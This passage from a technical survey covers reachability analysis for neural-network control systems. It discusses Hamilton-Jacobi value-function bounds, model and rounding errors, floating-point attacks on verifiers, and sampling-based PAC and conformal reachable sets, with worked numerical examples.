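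The Unicycle figures are also inconsistent. The printed operating domain limits the velocity to between −1 and 1, but the car starts at about 1.5, and the paper's own definition requires the domain to contain the initial set. If the printed domain is the one used, the backward sets for the avoid property omit all faster states, and the safety proof holds only if the car's speed stays within the limit when the proof switches to the backward sets. The reach proof is still valid because the forward set has to lie inside the certified box.

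The speed-up is relative to one other method that uses mixed-integer programs. In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took between 3 and 11 seconds for their Unicycle and Attitude proofs. These times are not directly comparable with FABRIC's, because the competition benchmarks had different networks, initial sets and specifications, and modelled the plants in continuous time. Still, the difference in times is large enough that FABRIC's results do not show an advantage over forward analysis in general.

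### Dimension and horizon

The inner methods have so far worked on systems with two to six state variables, over two to seven steps backward. Network size does not seem to be the main obstacle. On Attitude, CRISP took 5,297 seconds for a network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer and 5,401 seconds for one with 128, and the resulting sets were almost the same size.

The number of state variables matters more. Evenly spread samples become sparse as the dimension grows, so the candidates become less reliable and more of them fail the forward check. Boxes also fit less well. If the true must-set is a ball, the largest cube inside it fills 64% of the ball's volume in two dimensions, 6% in six and 0.1% in twelve. A union of many boxes would fill more, but the number required can grow exponentially with the dimension.

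Computing time and precision both limit the horizon. If the program encodes all the steps together, it grows with each one, as seen in BURNS's seventh step. If the tool instead uses each certified set as the next target, the losses compound. If each step loses a tenth of the achievable width in every variable, then after five steps the box has 59% of the achievable width and, in six dimensions, 4% of the achievable volume. With a contracting controller, each loss also grows as the computation goes further back.

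For these reasons, Akinwande and colleagues use forward analysis for at least three quarters of the horizon in all their tests, and backward analysis for the last 0.2 to 0.6 time units. They chose the split by hand and leave automating it to future work, along with using samples to narrow the domain before searching for an inner set.

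## Bounds on both sides from value functions

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes a single function of the state, and a bound on that function's error gives both an underapproximation and an overapproximation of the reachable set. The methods described so far compute the two separately.

The method describes the target by a function g that is at most zero inside it and positive outside, such as the distance to the target's edge, negated inside. The *value function* V assigns to each state the lowest value that g takes along the trajectory from that state within the available time. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable set because their trajectories enter the target within that time. If there is a disturbance, V is defined for either the best or the worst case.

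In the running example, the goal [0.5, 0.9] contains the states where g(x) = |x − 0.7| − 0.2 is at most zero. One step leads from x to 0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. The worst disturbance moves the next state 0.1 farther from 0.7, so the worst-case value after exactly one step is

V(x) = |0.5x − 0.7| − 0.1.

This is at most zero exactly on the must-set found earlier, [1.2, 1.6]. The most favourable disturbance would give the may-set, [0.8, 2.0].

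### The equation

For a plant in continuous time, V depends on the state x and the remaining time s. Suppose the system gets a little extra time, ds. It first moves from x to x + f·ds, where f is its velocity, and then has time s left. The new value V(x, s + ds) is the smaller of V(x, s) and V(x + f·ds, s). As ds shrinks to zero, this becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation in its simplest form:

∂V/∂s = min(0, H), where H = ∇V · f and V(x, 0) = g(x).

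The left side is the rate at which V changes as the horizon grows. The gradient ∇V lists the slope of V in each state variable, and H, the dot product of ∇V with the velocity, is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory. If H is negative, the system is moving towards lower values, so a longer horizon lowers V. If H is positive, V stays the same, because extra time cannot raise the lowest value already reached. The last condition gives V when the horizon is zero.

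The value function V usually has kinks, where it is not differentiable. It is the unique viscosity solution, a generalised solution that allows such kinks.

The classical solvers store V at grid points and advance it in small time steps. With 100 points per state variable, three variables require a million values and six require a trillion, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call this exponential growth the method's main challenge.

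Grids also introduce an error whose direction is unknown. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) points out that existing solvers generally do not account for this error, so their results are not guaranteed to be either overapproximations or underapproximations.

DeepReach, a method from 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate of V. This network is separate from any controller. Training reduces the *residual*, the amount by which the two sides of the equation differ, at randomly sampled points. Avoiding the grid makes larger systems tractable, but a small residual at the sampled points doesn't prove anything about the states between them.

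### One error bound, two sets

Suppose that L is a computed value function, and that it differs from the true V by at most ε everywhere. Then:

- If L(x) ≤ −ε, then V(x) ≤ 0. The states with L ≤ −ε form an underapproximation.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then L(x) ≤ ε. The states with L ≤ ε form an overapproximation.

The bound leaves the remaining states, with L between −ε and ε, undecided.

In the running example, suppose that training produces L(x) = |0.5x − 0.74| − 0.1. L differs from the true function by at most 0.04, but the engineer can prove only a bound of ε = 0.05. The states with L ≤ −0.05 run from 1.38 to 1.58, and those with L ≤ 0.05 from 1.18 to 1.78. The exact must-set, [1.2, 1.6], contains the first interval and lies inside the second. The states with L ≤ 0 run from 1.28 to 1.68, which is neither an overapproximation nor an underapproximation of the must-set.

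Each boundary moves by ε divided by the slope of L, here 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Where a value function is nearly flat, even a small error leaves a wide undecided region. The lowest value of L is −0.1, so the underapproximation is empty for any ε above 0.1.

### The best controller and the given network

Work on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability often treats the control input as still open. For an unsafe target, the controller tries to keep V high and the disturbance tries to lower it:

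H = max over u of the min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

A value of at most zero means that no controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set against the worst disturbance. With a fixed network N, there is no control input left to maximise over, so H becomes the minimum over w of ∇V · f(x, N(x), w). The states with V ≤ 0 then form the unsafe set's may-set for the whole horizon.

The two calculations can give different results for the same state. From 1.9 in the running example, a controller free to choose any input could choose −1.2 and bring the state between 0.6 and 0.8, inside the goal under every disturbance. The network outputs −0.95, and a disturbance of 0.1 then takes the state to 1.05, beyond the goal. A proof that some controller succeeds therefore does not show that the network will, although a proof that every controller fails does apply to the network if the analysis allowed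 all the inputs the network can produce.

### How CARe certifies a learned value function

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a bound ε for a learned value function. They first bound two quantities that a computer can check. One is the error at s = 0, where the learned function should equal g, and the other is the residual. If these are at most ε₁ and ε₂ over the whole domain, the error in V is at most

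ε = ε₁ + ε₂·s.

Adding ε₁ + ε₂·s to the learned function raises its rate of change in s by ε₂ but leaves its slopes in x unchanged, so H stays the same. The left side of the equation is then at least as large as the right side everywhere, so the new function lies above the true V by a standard comparison theorem. Subtracting the same amount from the learned function gives a function below V. The residual bound must hold wherever the relevant trajectories go, so the domain must contain them.

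CARe checks the bounds with dReal, a solver for formulas that may contain sines and exponentials. The solver searches for a state and time at which either error exceeds its limit. If it reports that none exists, the bounds are proved. If it reports a violation, which may be false because the solver works with a small numerical tolerance, CARe draws new training samples near that point, trains the network further and repeats the check.

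The paper demonstrates this on a double integrator, a plant whose states are position x₁ and velocity x₂ and whose input is acceleration. The value function is a network with one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, and the horizon is 1. The table shows the successive attempts.

| ε | Further training | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s (initial training) | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.27 | – | 22 s | Violation reported |
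| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | – | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.2187 | – | 237 s | Violation reported |

These runs took about three hours in total, and further training could not bring the error below 0.2187 even at the sampled points. The function g is x₁² + x₂² − R², and the text gives R² = 0.5, so the lowest value of g is −0.5. The final bound ε is loose because it is almost half that size. With this R², an underapproximation exists but may be small. The caption of the paper's figure gives a radius of 0.25, which would make the lowest value −0.0625. An accurately learned function would then never fall to −0.243, and the underapproximation would be empty. The figure shows only the overapproximation.

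CARe gives a proof, but its equation describes the best controller against the worst disturbance. If a trained controller replaced the free input in that equation, the proof would cover that controller instead. The formula given to dReal would then contain both the value function network and the controller network, and Solanki and colleagues already name network size as the practical limit.

Learned value functions without such proofs scale to much larger systems. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also studies the best controller, on systems with up to 13 state variables. Its training penalises errors that make unsafe states look safe more heavily than DeepReach's training does, which pushes the learned unsafe set towards an overapproximation. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation overapproximates the unsafe set. The trained network only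 approximates that solution, so its unsafe set must be enlarged further, based on the largest residual. They acknowledge that finitely many samples give only a probabilistic estimate of that residual.

Other provable bounds depend on the type of function or on how it was trained. *Relaxing The Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Equation To Construct Inner And Outer Bounds* (Jones and Peet, 2019) computes one polynomial below the value function and another above it for polynomial plants, which gives inner and outer approximations without a common ε. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) extends certified errors to value functions learned through reinforcement learning and also gives an inner and an outer set.

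### Two-sided bounds in discrete time

Tabbara and colleagues keep the grid but compute bounds that hold for every state in a cell. In their problem, the system must reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe set, and they reverse the sign so that a positive value means success. The function r is positive inside the goal, and l is positive outside the unsafe set. The score of a trajectory that arrives at step t is the smaller of r at step t and the lowest l up to then. The value of a state is the highest score over all controllers and arrival times. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 can shrink the contribution of each later step.

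The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It bounds r and l from below and above on each cell.
2. For every cell and control input, it simulates one step from the cell's centre and draws a box around the result. The box is large enough to contain the successors of the whole cell, because a known constant limits how far the plant can push two states apart.
3. It repeatedly updates a lower and an upper value for each cell. The lower value assumes the worst cell that the box touches as the successor, and the upper value assumes the best one.
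4. It splits the cells that remain undecided and repeats the calculation.

If the lower value is positive, some controller reaches the goal safely from every state in the cell. These cells form an underapproximation of the states from which a controller can succeed. If the upper value is at most zero, no controller succeeds from any state in the cell, and removing these cells leaves an overapproximation. To show that no controller succeeds, the calculation must cover every control input, since an untested one might do better. In the experiments, the controller can choose from at most nine inputs.

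With γ below 1, the bounds are sound after every update, so the user can stop early. A positive lower value also limits the arrival time t. If γ is 0.96, r never exceeds 0.5 and the lower value is 0.1, then 0.5·0.96ᵗ must be at least 0.1, so the system arrives within 39 steps.

The table shows the results for four of the five test systems on a laptop with 18 GB of memory.

| System | State variables | Time | Share of the state space decided |
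|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 292 s | 97.7% |
| Aircraft evasion | 3 | 1,301 s | 88.0% |
| Double integrator in the plane | 4 | 1,910 s | 94.3% |
| Bicycle model | 5 | 64 s | 11.5% |

The bicycle's time is short because the run stopped when the next round of splitting exceeded the laptop's memory. Rigorous bounds thus remove the uncertainty about the direction of the grid's error, but they don't remove the exponential growth.

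On the fifth system, a car with a fixed speed, the algorithm took 2.9 seconds for 1.7 million cells. ROCS 2.0, a tool that also produces sound underapproximations, took 18 seconds at a similar resolution and certified a smaller region. A conventional Hamilton-Jacobi solver took 8,046 seconds for the continuous-time version and gave no guarantee.

The bounds are proven for the discrete-time model. In the experiments, that model comes from numerically integrating a differential equation, so a proof about the differential equation itself would also have to bound the integration error. Tabbara and colleagues note that validated solvers can do this.

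Their main question is again what the best controller could achieve. But the oscillator has no control input, and neither does a plant with a fixed network once the network is part of its update rule. The method should therefore also apply to a neural feedback system without disturbance, if an engineer can bound how much the whole loop can increase the distance between states. None of the five experiments includes a neural controller.

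### A fixed network with uncertain measurements

RoVer-CoRe, by Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, does analyse a given controller. The controller receives x + e instead of the true state x, and the error e can take any value within known limits. Since the control law is fixed, both e and the disturbance w act against it:

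H = min over w and e of ∇V · f(x, N(x + e), w).

For simple controllers, RoVer-CoRe solves this minimisation exactly. For a neural network, it uses α,β-CROWN, a successor of α-CROWN, to bound the outputs for all readings possible at a given state, then minimises over that range. The range may include outputs the network never produces, which can only lower H and V and so enlarge the unsafe set. RoVer-CoRe computes a separate range at each grid point, so it keeps the dependence of the control on the state, which plain interval propagation loses.

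In one case study, an aircraft follows the centre line of a runway. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measure the network's errors on test images instead of analysing the network. When the error limits are wide enough to cover 99.68% of those errors, the calculation classifies the aircraft's starting state as safe for 20 seconds. The calculation took at most two seconds on a grid of about a million points.

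A second case study involves a rover whose position estimate becomes less accurate the longer it drives in the dark. Its network imitates a conventional planning controller. Computing the output ranges over 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving the equation took about 20 seconds. For the conventional controller, simulations of 10,000 random error sequences from each grid state missed many unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found.

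Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, which propagates sets, on a simpler version of the rover problem. The plant has three state variables, and the controller has two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. Both tools computed the states from which the rover could hit a round obstacle. NNV's set had 1.86 times the volume of RoVer-CoRe's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.17 times the volume for 2.5 seconds. NNV enclosed its set in a box at every step, so the wrapping effect made the difference grow. Without these boxes, the ratio at one second fell from 2.38 to 2.04, but the number of sets became unmanageable for longer horizons. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

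These ratios compare a guaranteed enclosure with a numerical approximation. NNV's method encloses every relevant state. RoVer-CoRe bounds the network rigorously at each grid point, but Lin and colleagues give no bound on the error from solving the equation on a grid, so the final set could omit some unsafe states. Some of NNV's extra volume may therefore come from providing a guarantee that RoVer-CoRe lacks. RoVer-CoRe also assumes, as immrax does, that the network reacts continuously, so its results do not automatically apply to a controller that holds its output between readings.

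## From the model to the physical system

Tools prove both kinds of containment for a model, but the physical system always differs from its model to some degree. Suppose the plant in the running example follows the rule next x = x + u + e, where the model error e is unknown but never exceeds 0.1 in size. The model, which omits e, leads from [1, 2] to [0.5, 1]. If e is 0.1, the real system reaches [0.6, 1.1] instead. It can then reach 1.05, which is outside the model's set, but not 0.55, which is inside it. The model's exact reachable set is therefore neither an overapproximation nor an underapproximation of the real system's reachable set.

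Treating e as a disturbance makes the overapproximation valid again. The interval [0.4, 1.1] contains the states reachable under any permitted error, including the actual one. But the overapproximation is also larger. After two steps it is [0.1, 0.65], more than twice as wide as the model's exact set, [0.25, 0.5].

The same interval would not be a sound underapproximation. A collision caused by some gust can happen because that gust may occur, but a collision under some model error shows only that one of the plants compatible with the error bound collides. The real plant may be a different one. An underapproximation for the real plant must therefore hold for every error, as the minimal and robust sets do, which leaves only [0.6, 0.9] after one step.

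After two steps the set is empty. The two errors together can move the state by up to 0.5·0.1 + 0.1 = 0.15 in either direction, so a state that the system can reach under every error would have to be at least 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4 and at most 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Halving the error bound to 0.05 keeps the set nonempty for only one more step. The set must eventually become empty because the controller halves the influence of the initial state at every step, while each step adds a new error.

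An engineer can still confirm an alarm when the set is empty. Starting from state 2, the system is between 0.35 and 0.65 after two steps, whatever the errors. If all states above 0.3 are unsafe, the real system violates the avoid property, although it is not certain to reach any particular state. The engineer can show this by overapproximating a single run with the model error included and checking that every state in the result is unsafe.

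Both approximations are guaranteed to be sound for the physical system only if the error bound is at least as large as the model's actual error. A larger bound than necessary keeps them sound but enlarges the overapproximation and shrinks the underapproximation.

### Models fitted to data

Fitting a plant model closely to measurements does not bound the model's error where no measurements were taken. Without such a bound, sets computed from the model are not guaranteed to overapproximate or underapproximate the plant's reachable sets.

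One remedy is to keep every linear model compatible with the data, instead of only the best one. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that do this with matrix zonotopes (zonotopes whose points are matrices). These methods need a bound on the noise. In practice, engineers choose the bound from data or by judgement, and the guarantee holds only if the noise never exceeds it. Gaussian noise has no finite bound. For nonlinear plants, the methods also need a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to another.

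### Between two readings

The plant keeps moving between the times when the controller reads its state and updates the input. Suppose a vehicle is at position 0 with speed 1, and the network holds the acceleration at −2 for one time unit. At the next reading the vehicle is back at 0, but halfway through it was at 0.25. If positions above 0.2 are unsafe, checking only at the two readings misses the violation.

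Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, therefore define safety over the whole reachable tube, which flowpipes enclose. A tool that checks only at the readings can still be sound if it adds a margin. If the magnitude of the acceleration never exceeds a and the readings are h apart, the position deviates from the straight line between two readings by at most a·h²/8. In the example this bound is 0.25, and with readings ten times as frequent it would be 0.0025.

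Discrete-time models often also contain the integration error mentioned in the previous section. For dx/dt = −x and a step of 0.1, the forward Euler method multiplies the state by 0.9, while the exact factor is about 0.905. Once the model error includes this difference, a violation at a reading is also a violation in continuous time, so ignoring the time between readings cannot produce a false refutation.

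Timing can cause another mismatch. In the model of Xiang and colleagues, each new control input takes effect at the moment of the reading, but a real processor needs time to compute it. If the delay is long enough to matter, the model has to include it.

### Sensors and perception

Measurement errors reach the plant through the network. If the sensor in the running example can be wrong by up to 0.2, the control input can be wrong by up to 0.1, and so can the next state. This has the same effect as a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. A network with steeper slopes would turn the same sensor error into a larger control error.

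An error limit is harder to find for a network that estimates the state from camera images, because there is usually no formula for the image the camera will record in a given state. Engineers therefore measure the errors on test images, as in the runway study with RoVer-CoRe. Unfamiliar light or weather can produce larger errors than any in the test.

Many systems also have more components than a sensor and a controller. In the thesis proposal *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober (2025) notes that recent methods can verify loops with a learned estimator and a learned controller. They cannot verify loops that also include an optimisation-based planner, or loops that combine a learned planner with standard localisation software or an adaptive controller.

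### Retraining and the finite horizon

A proof applies to one set of weights, and retraining changes them. Engineers can reuse the old proof if they can bound the difference between the old and new networks' outputs. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) computes such a bound to replace a large network with a smaller one that is easier to verify. It combines the two networks into one and applies reachability analysis to the difference between their outputs.

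In the running example, suppose the old proof allowed disturbances of up to 0.1, but gusts never exceed 0.05. The proof then also covers a retrained network whose output differs from the old network's by at most 0.05 everywhere in the computed sets.

A safety proof for five seconds also does not cover later times. To cover them, a tool can look for a set that the system never leaves once inside. In the running example with a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, every state in [−0.2, 2] leads to a state in [−0.2, 1.1]. These successors are still within [−0.2, 2], so the system stays in that interval forever. Checking this takes one overapproximated step, but finding a suitable set can be difficult. Refutations need no such extension, because a violation within five seconds also refutes safety over any longer horizon.

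### Rounding outward and inward

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. Suppose a tool keeps three decimals and has to store the interval [1/3, 4/3]. Rounding to the nearest value gives [0.333, 1.333], which extends past the original interval at the lower end and falls short of it at the upper end. The tool has to round outward, to [0.333, 1.334], for an overapproximation and inward, to [0.334, 1.333], for an underapproximation.

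In Goubault and Putot's slope method, only the last step rounds inward. If the smallest slope is 1/3, for example, the tool has to round it down to 0.333, because 0.334 could make the inner set too large.

Rounding errors are tiny at first, but like other errors, they can grow as the control loop repeats. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) tracks them with interval arithmetic. A proof about one trajectory over 1,000 steps needed numbers with 163 binary digits, compared with 53 in ordinary double precision.

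### When rounding invalidated a verifier's claim

Correct rounding in the verifier keeps a proof about the network's exact formula valid. But the processor that runs the network also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's results. They tested MIPVerify, which uses a mixed-integer linear program to check whether any change to an image within given limits can alter the label the network assigns. They darkened each image until MIPVerify only just certified the label as stable. They then used the solver to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random changes of less than a millionth per pixel until the running network gave a different label.

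Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of running the network's calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image within the permitted limits that contradicted the certificate. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified none of the borderline images. Looser bounds do not always prevent false certificates, however, since Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave one.

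Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited the way hardware adds numbers. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but 1 in double precision. They built such a sum into a network that recognises handwritten digits, as a hidden switch that depended on the precision. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. None of the eight verifiers they tested, including MIPVerify and members of the CROWN family, detected the switch. All eight also missed a switch that depended on the order of the additions, although none of the tested hardware and software settings activated it.

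Both studies concern deliberately constructed failures in classifiers, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch. But they show that a certificate for the exact formula may not hold for the running program. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation can cover the running program if the hardware always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier uses that order and the hardware's precision and rounding. A small controller on a dedicated processor may meet this condition more easily than a large network on a graphics card.

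Engineers can also bound the controller's rounding error and add it to the disturbance. For a cruise control system, *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) computes rigorous bounds of 0.146 for 16-bit arithmetic and 0.0000174 for 32-bit. These bounds assume exact inputs and known ranges for the state variables. The ranges came partly from simulations, so a safety proof would have to confirm that the system stays within them.

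### Reachable sets from samples

Without a reliable model, engineers can record many runs and estimate the reachable set from the end states, for example by taking their convex hull. Each end state is reachable, apart from measurement or simulation error, but the hull also includes the states between them. If the exact reachable set is convex, the hull is an underapproximation. Otherwise, it may contain unreachable states. For the robot that passes an obstacle on either side, the hull could include the obstacle.

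The hull is not generally an overapproximation either, because an untried run may end outside it. One exception is a linear loop without disturbance whose initial set is a polytope. In that case, the hull of the end states of the runs from all the corners is the exact reachable set.

Samples can, however, give the probability that a new run ends outside their hull. For a system with one state variable, the hull of 99 end states drawn independently from the same distribution runs from the smallest to the largest. Ignoring ties, a hundredth end state drawn the same way is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It lies outside the hull only if it comes first or last, so the probability is 2%. This holds for any plant and any network, but only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

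The 2% is an average over all the sets of 99 samples that the engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can do worse. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee therefore uses two numbers. With confidence 1 − β in the sampling, the computed set misses a new end state with probability at most ε. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare three ways to obtain one:

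- The *holdout method* tests a finished set on fresh samples and counts how many lie outside.
- *Scenario optimisation* finds the smallest set of a given form that contains the samples, or all but a few of them, and derives ε from the number of samples and adjustable parameters.
- *Conformal prediction* scores each fresh sample by how far it lies from the estimate, then resizes the set so that it includes all samples up to a certain score.

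If all M fresh samples in a holdout test lie inside the set, ε is 1 − β^(1/M). With 100 samples and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), ε is about 3%. Dietrich and colleagues tested the methods on a chaotic oscillator with β = 10⁻⁹. The holdout method gave an average ε of 2.3% with 1,500 samples and 0.7% with 15,000, compared with 2.8% and 0.8% for conformal prediction. They generally prefer the holdout method or scenario optimisation because conformal prediction needs more data for the same kind of guarantee.

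None of these guarantees means that the set contains every reachable state. Even with an ε of 0.7%, up to seven runs in a thousand may end outside it, and those may be the runs that collide. The set may also contain unreachable states, so an alarm may be false.

Sampling can still be useful before the final proof. Rober is developing an approximate method, guided by simulation, for use during network training. In an early test it took 0.33 seconds, compared with 31.80 seconds for a sound method. The sets it computes may omit some trajectories, but the engineer would still verify the finished network with a sound method.

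### A conformal method from 2026

The method of Huang, Zhang and colleagues, called CDDR, needs no noise bound. In their main experiment it works as follows:

1. It fits a linear model to 100 training trajectories.
2. For each of 100 further trajectories, it predicts the states from the initial state and the control inputs. The trajectory's score is its largest prediction error at any step, measured in standard deviations.
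3. It takes the second-largest score as the threshold.
4. It propagates the initial set and the set of permitted control inputs through the model, and enlarges the result at each step by the threshold times the standard deviation.

With 95% confidence, a new trajectory then has at least a 95% probability of staying inside the sets at every step. A longer horizon does not require more trajectories, because each trajectory has only one score.

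The test system had five state variables, Gaussian noise and a horizon of five steps. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times, fewer than 95% of trajectories had scores below the threshold in 3.7% of the repetitions. With a standard conformal threshold, which guarantees 95% only on average, this happened in 44.2% of them.

They also changed the initial states and the controller after calibration. CDDR's sets still contained at least 99.98% of the trajectories on average. For two methods that calibrate the sets directly on the states, this share fell to 66.7% and 11.3% in the hardest case, although CDDR's sets had about six times the volume of theirs. The stated guarantee does not cover such changes. Extending it would require enlarging the sets by a bound on the model error, and the paper leaves computing this bound from data to future work.

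With bounded noise that was independent in each variable, matrix zonotopes produced sets with 47 million times the volume of CDDR's on average, even with the true noise bound as input. In five dimensions, this is a factor of about 34 per variable. With a simpler type of noise, the volume was only 2.6 times as large. The matrix zonotope sets contain every trajectory that the noise bound permits, whereas CDDR's may leave out 5%.

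None of the test systems has a neural controller. CDDR would work with one whose outputs stay within the permitted range, but it treats every value in that range as possible at every state. Ignoring how the control input depends on the state can make the sets much too large. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) instead adds conformal error bounds to a learned model of the plant, which network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can analyse. It gives a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe when its initial state is drawn from a given distribution.
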